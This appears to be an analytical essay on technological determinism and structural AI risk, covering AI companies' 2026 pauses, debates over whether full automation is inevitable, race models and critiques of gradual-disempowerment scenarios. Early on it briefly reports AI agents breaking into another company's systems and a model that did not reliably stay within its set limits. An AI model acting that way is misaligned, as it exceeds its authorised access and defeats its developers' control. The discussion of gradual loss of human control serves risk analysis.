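In 2026 some AI companies stopped parts of their work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

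A simple calculation shows why a lead matters. Suppose the leading company is L months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for D months, while the rival continues at the same speed. The date at which somebody first builds a given system then moves back by

the smaller of D and L.

If the leading company is three months ahead, a two-week pause by that company delays the whole field by two weeks, but a year-long pause delays it by only three months. A company with no lead delays only itself by pausing. If every company paused for a year, the whole field would be delayed by a year. Anthropic's condition makes sense on this reasoning, but if every company adopted it, only a clear leader would ever have to stop.

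Anthropic and its rival OpenAI nevertheless paused some training in the summer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a partial pause of several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

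These decisions are evidence against a hard claim that competition forces companies to continue whatever happens. They are weaker examples of resisted temptation in AI Impacts' sense, because a model that ignores its instructions could also drive away its developer's customers and lead to lawsuits. The pauses were also partial or short, and they did not bind any other company.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader set of measures, which were placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step a company can take without its rivals.

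A binding limit on the whole American AI industry would require government action, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that the president opposes slowing down. His refusal makes a halt across the field less likely for now, but it was a political decision, and another president with the same technology and foreign rivals could decide differently.

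## Who argues that the future of AI is fixed?

Few writers on structural AI risk, or their critics, say that people are powerless to change where AI leads. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, come close to saying so in *The future of AI is already written*. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley rather than a ship's captain choosing a destination. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. In this comparison, the valley floor is a world in which machines do virtually every job.

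The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply to Mechanize, so its authors have a commercial interest in the argument. Drago (2025), who co-founded a company working on a rival kind of AI, says in *Technocalvinism* that the authors need engineers to think the future is settled so that the engineers will help build it. He adds that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. That doesn't follow, because someone can be sure that something will happen and still want it sooner.

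The argument has four steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in a largely fixed order.
2. Societies can refuse a technology that has good substitutes. If it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, they can only delay it.
3. AI that replaces workers will likely be far more competitive in the long run than AI that assists them.
4. Full automation is therefore inevitable, and people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

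The claims about a fixed order and irresistible technologies are hard autonomy claims, softened only by words like "roughly". The claim about competitiveness is soft, because Barnett and colleagues say only that full automation will "likely" win. Their conclusion can't be more certain than this premise. If there is an 80% chance that full automation proves more competitive, then even someone certain that the most competitive technology always prevails should, on this argument, be only 80% sure that full automation will come.

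Barnett and colleagues are also less certain about AI's social effects. They think the benefits of automating every job will "likely" far exceed the costs. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years. Heilbroner combined the same two positions in 1967, taking a hard determinist view of technology's autonomy and a soft one of how it shapes society.

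### A fixed order of inventions

Barnett and colleagues argue for a fixed order by pointing out that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that smelters still use to make aluminium. Such cases, like those on Ogburn and Thomas's list, show that inventors are replaceable, but they leave out any technologies that nobody invented.

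Isolated civilisations provide better evidence because they shared no books or markets. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years. Both societies had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that problems often have only one efficient solution.

Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which his opponents list among the things that separate civilisations invented independently. People in Mesoamerica made wheeled toys but no carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts. He also mentions Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years, and the large parts of the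 world that never developed states of their own.

Mexico has wheels now, so a determinist could say that the wheel merely arrived late. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, since anyone can say that a missing invention is still on its way. He also points out that spreading an invention is different from inventing it. He is right that the wheel counts against a fixed order of invention. But European wheels came to Mexico with a conquering army, much as Dafoe's theory would predict. Even if only one society invents something, competition can spread it to all the others, so the example is weaker evidence that countries could keep AI out once somebody has built it.

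Even a fixed order of inventions would leave much of history open, because the same basic invention can have different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but written Chinese needs thousands of characters, and they mostly kept using carved blocks. Printing with movable type spread quickly in Europe, where alphabets need only a few dozen letters.

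One person's decision may also have large effects. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had fired back, the survivors might have taken centuries to rebuild the industries that AI requires. But not every small event has lasting effects, as Arthur showed with his model of competing technologies.

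### Technologies that nobody can refuse

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams could generate electricity nearly as cheaply. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because no other weapon is a close substitute. They also describe three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

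In all three cases, some governments tried to hold back a technology that people elsewhere were free to use. This is good evidence that one country's ban will probably fail, which is close to the robustness claim. The inevitability claim also covers a case these three don't test, in which every government able to build a technology agrees to a ban and can check that the others keep to it. Nuclear weapons come closer to testing that case, with mixed results. Nine countries have them, while Japan and Germany do not, partly because the United States has promised to defend them.

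Drago objects that the claim narrows as the essay goes on. At first the claim is that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" when conditions allow, but later it is that only those with overwhelming advantages are sure to emerge. He thinks nobody can test the later version, because a determinist can always say that a technology people refused had too small an advantage. Barnett and colleagues say something like this about human cloning, which they think would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. That is reasonable for cloning, but to make the general claim testable, they would have to say in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be before people can no longer refuse the technology.

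Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments subsidised wind and solar power while they were still too expensive to compete, and manufacturers gradually learned to make the equipment cheaply. Whether a technology has a substitute therefore depends partly on what people chose to develop earlier. Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of a substitute as a fact people must accept, but people may be able to change it.

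### Must AI replace workers?

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room to explain why full automation should win. A vacuum cleaner helps a person, but somebody still has to be in every room. A company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no human workers. They think the same reasoning applies to almost every job, and that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind.

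Drago thinks AI that assists people might remain competitive. He expects workers who fear replacement to pay for tools that keep them useful, and he thinks companies selling to millions of individuals would get feedback faster than those selling to large employers. He also proposes models trained on one person's knowledge and values, and extremely capable systems for narrow tasks. He thinks so few researchers can advance the technology that their choices about what to build make a real difference.

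He admits he can't guarantee any of this will work. His case is most persuasive while AI systems still make mistakes that people can catch. If a robot could clean a room as well as a person and at a lower price, the person would need another advantage, such as customers who prefer human cleaners or a law that protects the job.

### Does only the timing remain?

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that people can only delay full automation, not prevent it, the delay could matter a great deal. As an invented example, if full automation today would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each year of safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk, waiting ten years would reduce it to about 7% (20% × 0.9¹⁰). Waiting would also have drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to produce medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and some people would die before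 a delayed cure arrived. But weighing those lives against safety only makes sense if people can choose when to automate, which may be the most important choice they have.

Keller, who replied to the essay in *Water Above the Ocean*, is a self-described technodeterminist but worries about full automation, where Barnett and colleagues say "We should be glad". Keller thinks that how a society produces things largely predicts what the society is like. Rice farmers need shared irrigation, for example, while a family can grow wheat mostly on its own. By the same reasoning, Keller shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues about governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour.

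Keller also points out that plenty of water never reaches the bottom of the valley. Some stays in lakes and glaciers far above the sea, and some ice has been frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. These examples show that a society can resist strong incentives for a long time, though Keller concedes that in a feudal age stronger neighbours would have conquered such inefficient societies.

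Even when an outcome is inevitable, people may be able to choose a better way of reaching it. Keller believes that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Keller's determinism about social effects is soft, since it allows people to slow a trend and influence how it ends. This view doesn't lead Keller to want a halt to AI progress. Keller expects decent odds of a good future and does not want the United States to stop alone.

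### Strong and weak transformationalists

People better known than the founders of Mechanize have also called the transformation inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think this change is certain, while weak ones think it is likely.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took the strong view in 1983, when he wrote that technology would bring about a "singularity", a break beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He was more confident that it would happen than about how. Ten years later he gave three reasons to expect it: technical progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines could improve themselves, and people would do anything to gain a competitive advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a general law of progress, under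 which growth in each technology eventually levels off but a new technology takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He expects the singularity in the mid-2040s and has called it our "destiny".

Fisher and Severini also count Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a strong transformationalist, because in 2021 he called the coming future "unstoppable". They classify Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, the same way, although much of his book *The Coming Wave* is about how governments might contain the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weak view in 2009. He thought radical change would follow if current trends continued and superintelligence was possible, and that both conditions were probable but not guaranteed.

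According to Fisher and Severini, a strong transformationalist must be certain that machines can be intelligent, that the past is a reliable guide to the distant future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Such long-range predictions have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

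Rapid progress in AI supports the weak position but can't establish the strong one. Investors and governments were paying for that progress, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if they tried to stop.

Critics can also find more determinism in a text than is there. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will cause human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms. They concluded that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each prefers. That exception leaves room for people to change the outcome. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR says communities can refuse harmful systems. MIRI's warning is therefore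 a claim about what will happen if people don't intervene, since it would make little sense for MIRI to propose an off switch if it thought nobody could use one.

### Inevitability in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that one frequent idea in US Senate hearings was that AI is inevitable. The study covered six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach used thematic analysis to examine what lawmakers heard about AI and how they talked about it, marking passages of up to six lines and grouping them by the ideas they expressed.

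William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush.

These statements are weaker than the claim that the future of AI is fixed. Dally was talking about algorithms that researchers had already published. Nobody can unpublish them, but that does not mean anyone must build more powerful systems. Blumenthal predicted that nobody would pause AI, and he could believe that without believing that nobody could. Leach acknowledges that Altman, who also testified, never explicitly called AI inevitable, and infers the assumption from the options Altman described.

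The study gives representative quotations but does not count how often each idea came up, so it cannot show how widespread the belief was. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the appendix lists eight of the 21 witnesses simply as industry and five more as having current or past industry ties. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause.

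Leach sees a contradiction in companies' claims that AI is inevitable and that strict regulation would stop its progress. The companies could reply that AI will certainly arrive somewhere, but regulation might prevent the United States from building it first. That reply makes the two claims consistent and also gives the United States a reason to race.

### How the belief can make itself true

Someone who thinks a race cannot be stopped has a reason to join it. Imagine two AI companies that can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. A company that races alone gets 4, because it wins but takes more risk, and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Write p for the chance, in one company's opinion, that the other will race. On average, the company then expects

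5(1 − p) from holding back, and 4(1 − p) + 2p from racing.

Racing is the better choice for a company when p, the probability it assigns to the other company racing, is above one third. Both companies therefore race if each puts p at 50%, but hold back if each puts it at 20%, even though the technology and the payoffs are the same. Someone who convinced both companies that the race was unstoppable could raise p from 20% to 50% and so help cause the race.

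Beliefs about a rival do not always matter this much. In the earlier two-developer market, once the faster developer won a large enough share of sales, each developer earned more by being fast, whatever its rival did. A penalty could change that, but legislators who think nobody can slow AI have little reason to vote for one. If senators share Blumenthal's expectation that no pause will happen, they may not try to arrange one.

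Investments made on the assumption that AI will transform everything can also become a reason to keep developing it. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such promises lead to "lock-in", because investors expect returns and governments have to deliver what they promised.

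Talk of inevitability can therefore cause structural risk by pushing careful companies to hurry and discouraging governments from making rules. But that effect would also be evidence against the hard claim. A race that happens because people expect it might not happen if they expected something else, so its outcome depends on what they do. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors "have come to believe it is so".

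They do not measure how much the belief contributes, and other causes could be enough to keep a race to build AI going without it. The mistaken American belief in a Soviet missile lead is at least a precedent, and it lasted until satellite photographs corrected it. An AI company that sees its rival buying more chips every month will probably need similar evidence, such as reports from inspectors both companies let in, before it believes that the rival is holding back.

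## Which version of determinism do structural AI risk claims need, and do the critiques refute it?

The claim that nothing can stop AI from replacing every worker requires hard determinism. Most writers on structural risk make weaker claims, which can be true even if hard determinism is false. Whether historians and sociologists have refuted a particular claim therefore depends on the minimum it must assume about how technology affects society (the shaping claim) and how technology develops (the autonomy claim).

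### What each claim has to assume

The possibility claim, that AI can raise the risk of harm through structure even without misuse or malfunction, needs only a soft shaping claim. This softer claim is that, in at least one realistic situation, AI changes people's incentives in a way that makes serious harm more likely. The possibility claim does not depend on the autonomy claim. Even if engineers chose every detail of a system for tracking submarines, and could have built something quite different, a rival that fears losing its submarines still has a reason to fire first.

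To refute the possibility claim, a critic would have to show that every proposed mechanism fails. A single mechanism can fail, as Lynn White's did when riders turned out to be able to use a heavy lance without stirrups. If AI proves bad at finding submarines, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example becomes much weaker, but they also give examples about hacking and monopoly. Pinch and Bijker's finding that different groups saw different things in the same bicycle suggests that people's responses to AI will be harder to predict, but it gives no reason to think people will ignore a change in what they stand to gain or lose.

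The robustness claim requires that in many situations no single actor could change the risk much by acting differently, but it allows that all the actors together could. When the claim depends on someone else taking over from an actor who holds back, it also requires the soft autonomy claim that others are likely to build what one developer refuses to build.

Case studies can test this claim more directly. They would count against it if they showed that single organisations often changed the course of a technology and nobody later undid the change. The 1934 ban on recumbent bicycles in racing is better evidence that coordination works than that one organisation can make such a change alone, because the body responsible made rules for the whole sport. The claim is about "many situations", so a few counterexamples can't refute it. Refuting it would require counting how often one actor made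 a difference in a fair sample of situations.

The default claim, that structural pressures will probably lead to catastrophe without coordinated action, assumes far more. AI has to become good enough to replace people nearly everywhere, and companies and governments have to use it to do so. Institutions and protest then have to fail to offset the pressure, and the resulting loss of human influence has to be catastrophic. If each of these four steps has the same probability given the ones before it, that probability has to be about 84% for all four to have a 50% chance of happening. The default claim therefore needs a soft but very strong shaping claim and a soft autonomy claim that AI will keep improving unless people coordinate to stop it. Every case in which people redesigned, delayed or regulated a technology under similar pressure counts against it.

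The default claim also needs a clear boundary for "coordinated action". If every strike, lawsuit and new law counts, the claim describes a world in which nobody reacts, which few people expect. The claim is more useful if the default includes existing laws, scattered protests and ordinary elections, and "coordinated action" means only agreements that bind most of the companies or states involved.

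Even this version is not a forecast. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% without such agreements and 10% with them, and people have a 70% chance of reaching them. The overall risk is then

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%.

The default claim would be true, but catastrophe would still be unlikely.

The inevitability claim needs hard determinism about both autonomy and shaping, because the outcome must occur under every policy, even a worldwide agreement. History cannot strictly refute a claim limited to AI, but it gives little reason to believe it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. If catastrophe were inevitable, their advice to build norms and institutions for AI could at most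 change when it came.

| Claim | Least it needs from the shaping claim | Least it needs from the autonomy claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Soft: AI worsens incentives in at least one realistic case | Nothing | Every proposed mechanism fails |
| Robustness | Soft: in many situations, harm hardly depends on one actor | Soft, where it relies on replacement: others build what one actor refuses to build | Single actors often change the outcome for good |
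| Default | Soft but very strong: pressure outweighs institutions and backlash | Soft: AI keeps improving unless people coordinate | Institutions or protest often offset similar pressure |
| Inevitability | Hard | Hard | Any workable way to prevent the outcome |

### Jedlička's case against gradual catastrophe

Most critics in STS attack hard determinism. Petr Jedlička also attacks a weaker kind in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He defines weak determinism as the view that society and technology influence each other but technical momentum still has priority. In a 2025 talk, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, he criticized AI scenarios, saying that models often underestimate the chance that technical progress will slow, stop or reverse.

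His two main targets are *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

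She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made people unsure what to believe, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggling with their own crises cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

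Jedlička says that feedback in both papers takes "exclusively the form of positive feedback", which reinforces a change. He thinks the papers ignore negative feedback, which dampens a change as a thermostat does. He also thinks they portray people as onlookers while society slides towards disaster, although history suggests that people would fight back.

Jedlička describes several ways this could happen. People act on what they believe, as when customers ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If workers believe AI caused their dismissal, they may turn against AI even if the real cause was a bad business decision. Such beliefs can lead to organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by feeding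 them bad data. Jedlička expects stronger resistance later, partly because many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals who can organise well.

Reactions may also differ between people and between countries. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent systems that seem to limit their freedom. The European Union's protections for workers might soften job losses, and China's government can tightly control how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes it.

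He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause by expecting extremely powerful AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. A prediction that AI is unstoppable could then frighten people into stopping it, which would make the prediction false.

### Do the scenarios leave out resistance?

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have answered Jedlička in print, but their papers already contain part of an answer. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists strikes and boycotts among the ways people influence the economy. It also notes that very harmful cultural practices have tended to disappear along with the communities that followed them, and that societies slowly learn to resist dangers such as spam and online radicalisation. Governments have to avoid antagonising their own soldiers and police too much, and the public has kept revolution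 as a last resort.

All of these are negative feedback, so Jedlička's word "exclusively" is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these restraints. Strikers lose their leverage if AI can do their jobs, and a government with automated police and better surveillance may be able to stop protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objection that states, markets and culture will keep one another in check, by arguing that influence between them can just as easily do harm. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes.

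Kasirzadeh's paper is closer to Jedlička's description. In her scenario, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. A universal basic income might have helped people who lost their jobs, but companies resist the taxes it would require. Protests and riots make the crisis worse. Her diagram of rising danger still allows for temporary recoveries, and she asks in a footnote how to recognise the point at which negative feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process".

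A narrower version of Jedlička's complaint survives, which is that neither paper explains when resistance would succeed. A small model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let x be the share of society's important decisions that AI makes instead of people, and suppose that competition adds 5 percentage points to it each year. With no resistance, AI would make every decision after 20 years. Now suppose people push back harder as the share grows, and keep all their leverage. The yearly change in x is then

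0.05 − 0.16x,

and the share stops rising at about 31%. But if people lose leverage as AI takes over their jobs, including those of soldiers and police, the yearly change becomes

0.05 − 0.16x(1 − x).

The share then keeps rising until AI makes every decision, which takes about 55 years. Resistance delays this by 35 years but does not prevent it.

If people resist harder, at 0.25 instead of 0.16, the share settles at about 28%, even though their leverage still fades. But if a crisis suddenly pushed the share above about 72%, people would be too weak to stop it from rising the rest of the way. So Jedlička can be right that resistance works even if Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI weakens it, as long as people resist hard enough while they have leverage.

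His point about anticipation matters because people who react to AI before it arrives will do so when their leverage is greatest. In 2023, while studios still needed them, American screenwriters struck for 148 days, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. The machine-breakers had mixed results. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the textile industry continued to mechanise. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines did better, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale.

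How quickly leverage fades is also disputed. In an online discussion of AI and disempowerment, one commenter argued that ordinary people gained power when firearms made mass armies useful, and will lose it when AI weapons make such armies useless. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that modern armies are already small and could crush much larger uprisings, but that economic power and culture restrain them. If so, automating the army would remove only some of the restraints on a government.

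The differences between countries may also be less protective than Jedlička suggests. If countries that limit AI fall behind, European workers could keep their protections only for as long as Europe could withstand being less competitive. That might be many years, as it was for Tokugawa Japan, or only a few.

Jedlička accepts that resistance may fail to prevent disempowerment, that a government might crush a revolt and emerge stronger, and that society could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He uses his mechanisms to imagine more futures but does not estimate how likely each one is. A wider range of futures can be just as dangerous on average. Suppose a smooth decline carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If there is instead a 50% chance of a successful backlash (with a 10% risk), a 25% chance of a smooth decline and a 25% chance of a violent conflict (with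 a 70% risk), the overall risk is still 30%. He gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but they do not establish how large the risk is.

### Is soft determinism trivially true?

Soft determinist claims can be false, as White's claim about the stirrup probably is, so they are not truisms, even though almost every technology makes something more likely. The difference a technology makes may be too small to matter, but researchers can sometimes estimate it, as Andersen and colleagues did for the heavy plough. A soft claim is worth making if it names a mechanism and gives some idea of how much difference the technology makes.

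For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask, for example, whether dangerous abilities spread easily to other users and whether competition comes to seem winner-take-all. The answers may differ for submarine-tracking systems, chatbots and drones. A theory that gives different answers for different technologies isn't a truism, and evidence can count against it.

The objection does succeed against anyone who shows only that AI could cause harm through structure and then demands drastic measures. A ban that costs billions needs more support than the claim that such harm is possible, because people have to know whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost.

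### Soft premises and hard conclusions

Critics also accuse determinists of defending a soft claim and then drawing a hard conclusion from it, which philosophers call a "motte and bailey".

A commenter made this accusation against the Mechanize founders' essay in the online discussion, saying that it never settled how inevitable technology is. The discussion also quotes a comment written two years earlier by Barnett, who co-wrote the essay. He described a future in which people gradually hand power to AI, but put its chance at no more than 50%, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the danger and take steps against it.

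Kulveit and colleagues are sometimes inconsistent too. In one passage they say an advanced state "might be able to" predict unrest and shut it down, but later they say AI-powered security "eliminates the possibility of meaningful protest or revolution". They are just as firm that decision-makers who resist will be displaced.

The best defence is that the strong sentence about protest describes a scenario, and that the paper's main conclusion is only that gradual progress in AI poses a substantial risk. That conclusion can still hold if "will" is replaced with "may" throughout, so that decision-makers who resist *may* be displaced and governments *may* be able to suppress protest. The default claim needs these outcomes to be very likely, so the weaker wording does not support it.

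### Does "structure" hide the people responsible?

Talk of structure can make it harder to see who makes the decisions and profits from them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as "unintentional" and includes "AI displaces human labour" as an event in the process. But managers dismiss workers on purpose, even if they don't intend a catastrophe. Leo Marx made the same complaint about the claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed the American South.

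Word choice can affect policy. *Dimensional Characterization* concludes that this risk would have to be managed largely "downstream", by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs. Naming the managers in the description might also suggest changes to employment law, and naming the developers might raise questions about what they were building. Dotson notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism.

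Structural explanations can identify people who made choices and also suggest why replacing those people might not be enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for example, explain what Uber's engineers did, why, and which executive they hoped to impress. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues say that companies building AI have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits.

Competition excuses some choices better than others. In the two-developer market, it gave each developer a reason to hurry, but no reason to lobby against a penalty that would also bind its rival, because both would earn more with the penalty. A company that opposes such a rule may think it is badly written, or that foreign rivals would ignore it. But it may also expect to win the race while others bear the harm from accidents. In that case, it helps maintain the pressure it blames for its behaviour, and critics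 are right to hold it responsible.

### Is hard determinism a straw man?

Writers who make structural AI risk claims could object that critics of determinism refute a weaker position than the one these writers hold. Whether the objection is right depends on which claim the critic is answering.

Refuting hard determinism does not refute the possibility claim. A technology can give two nuclear powers a new reason to fear each other even if people shape it and its effects vary from one country to another. A critic who cites the history of the bicycle against the possibility claim is therefore attacking a straw man. Jedlička's account of resistance also does not refute the claim, because resistance that usually succeeds may sometimes fail.

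Critics can answer the robustness claim by showing that a careful company can keep its customers, or that nobody could replace a company that stopped. Waymo's success with careful testing is a small piece of evidence of this kind. Arguing that companies could agree to slow down does not answer the claim, because such an agreement is consistent with it.

Jedlička's criticism of the default claim is fair. The claim has to assume that competitive pressure will outlast protest, elections and regulation, which Jedlička questions and neither of the papers he criticises shows. But he has not shown that resistance would win, so the default claim is unproven rather than refuted. He would be unfair to Kasirzadeh if he treated her story as a prediction, because she says only that there is "no inherent reason" to consider an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one. Some sentences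 in *Gradual Disempowerment* come closer to the default claim, so his criticism applies more to that paper.

The inevitability claim has defenders, including the founders of Mechanize. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that their "complete technological determinism" denies human agency and ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He describes a race between people who build technology for coordination and people who try to make human labour worthless.

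Critics who attribute the inevitability claim to writers on structural risk are therefore misrepresenting them. Kasirzadeh, for instance, wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share warnings when harms build up, with central oversight of the most advanced AI. This proposal makes sense only if people can act on the warnings.
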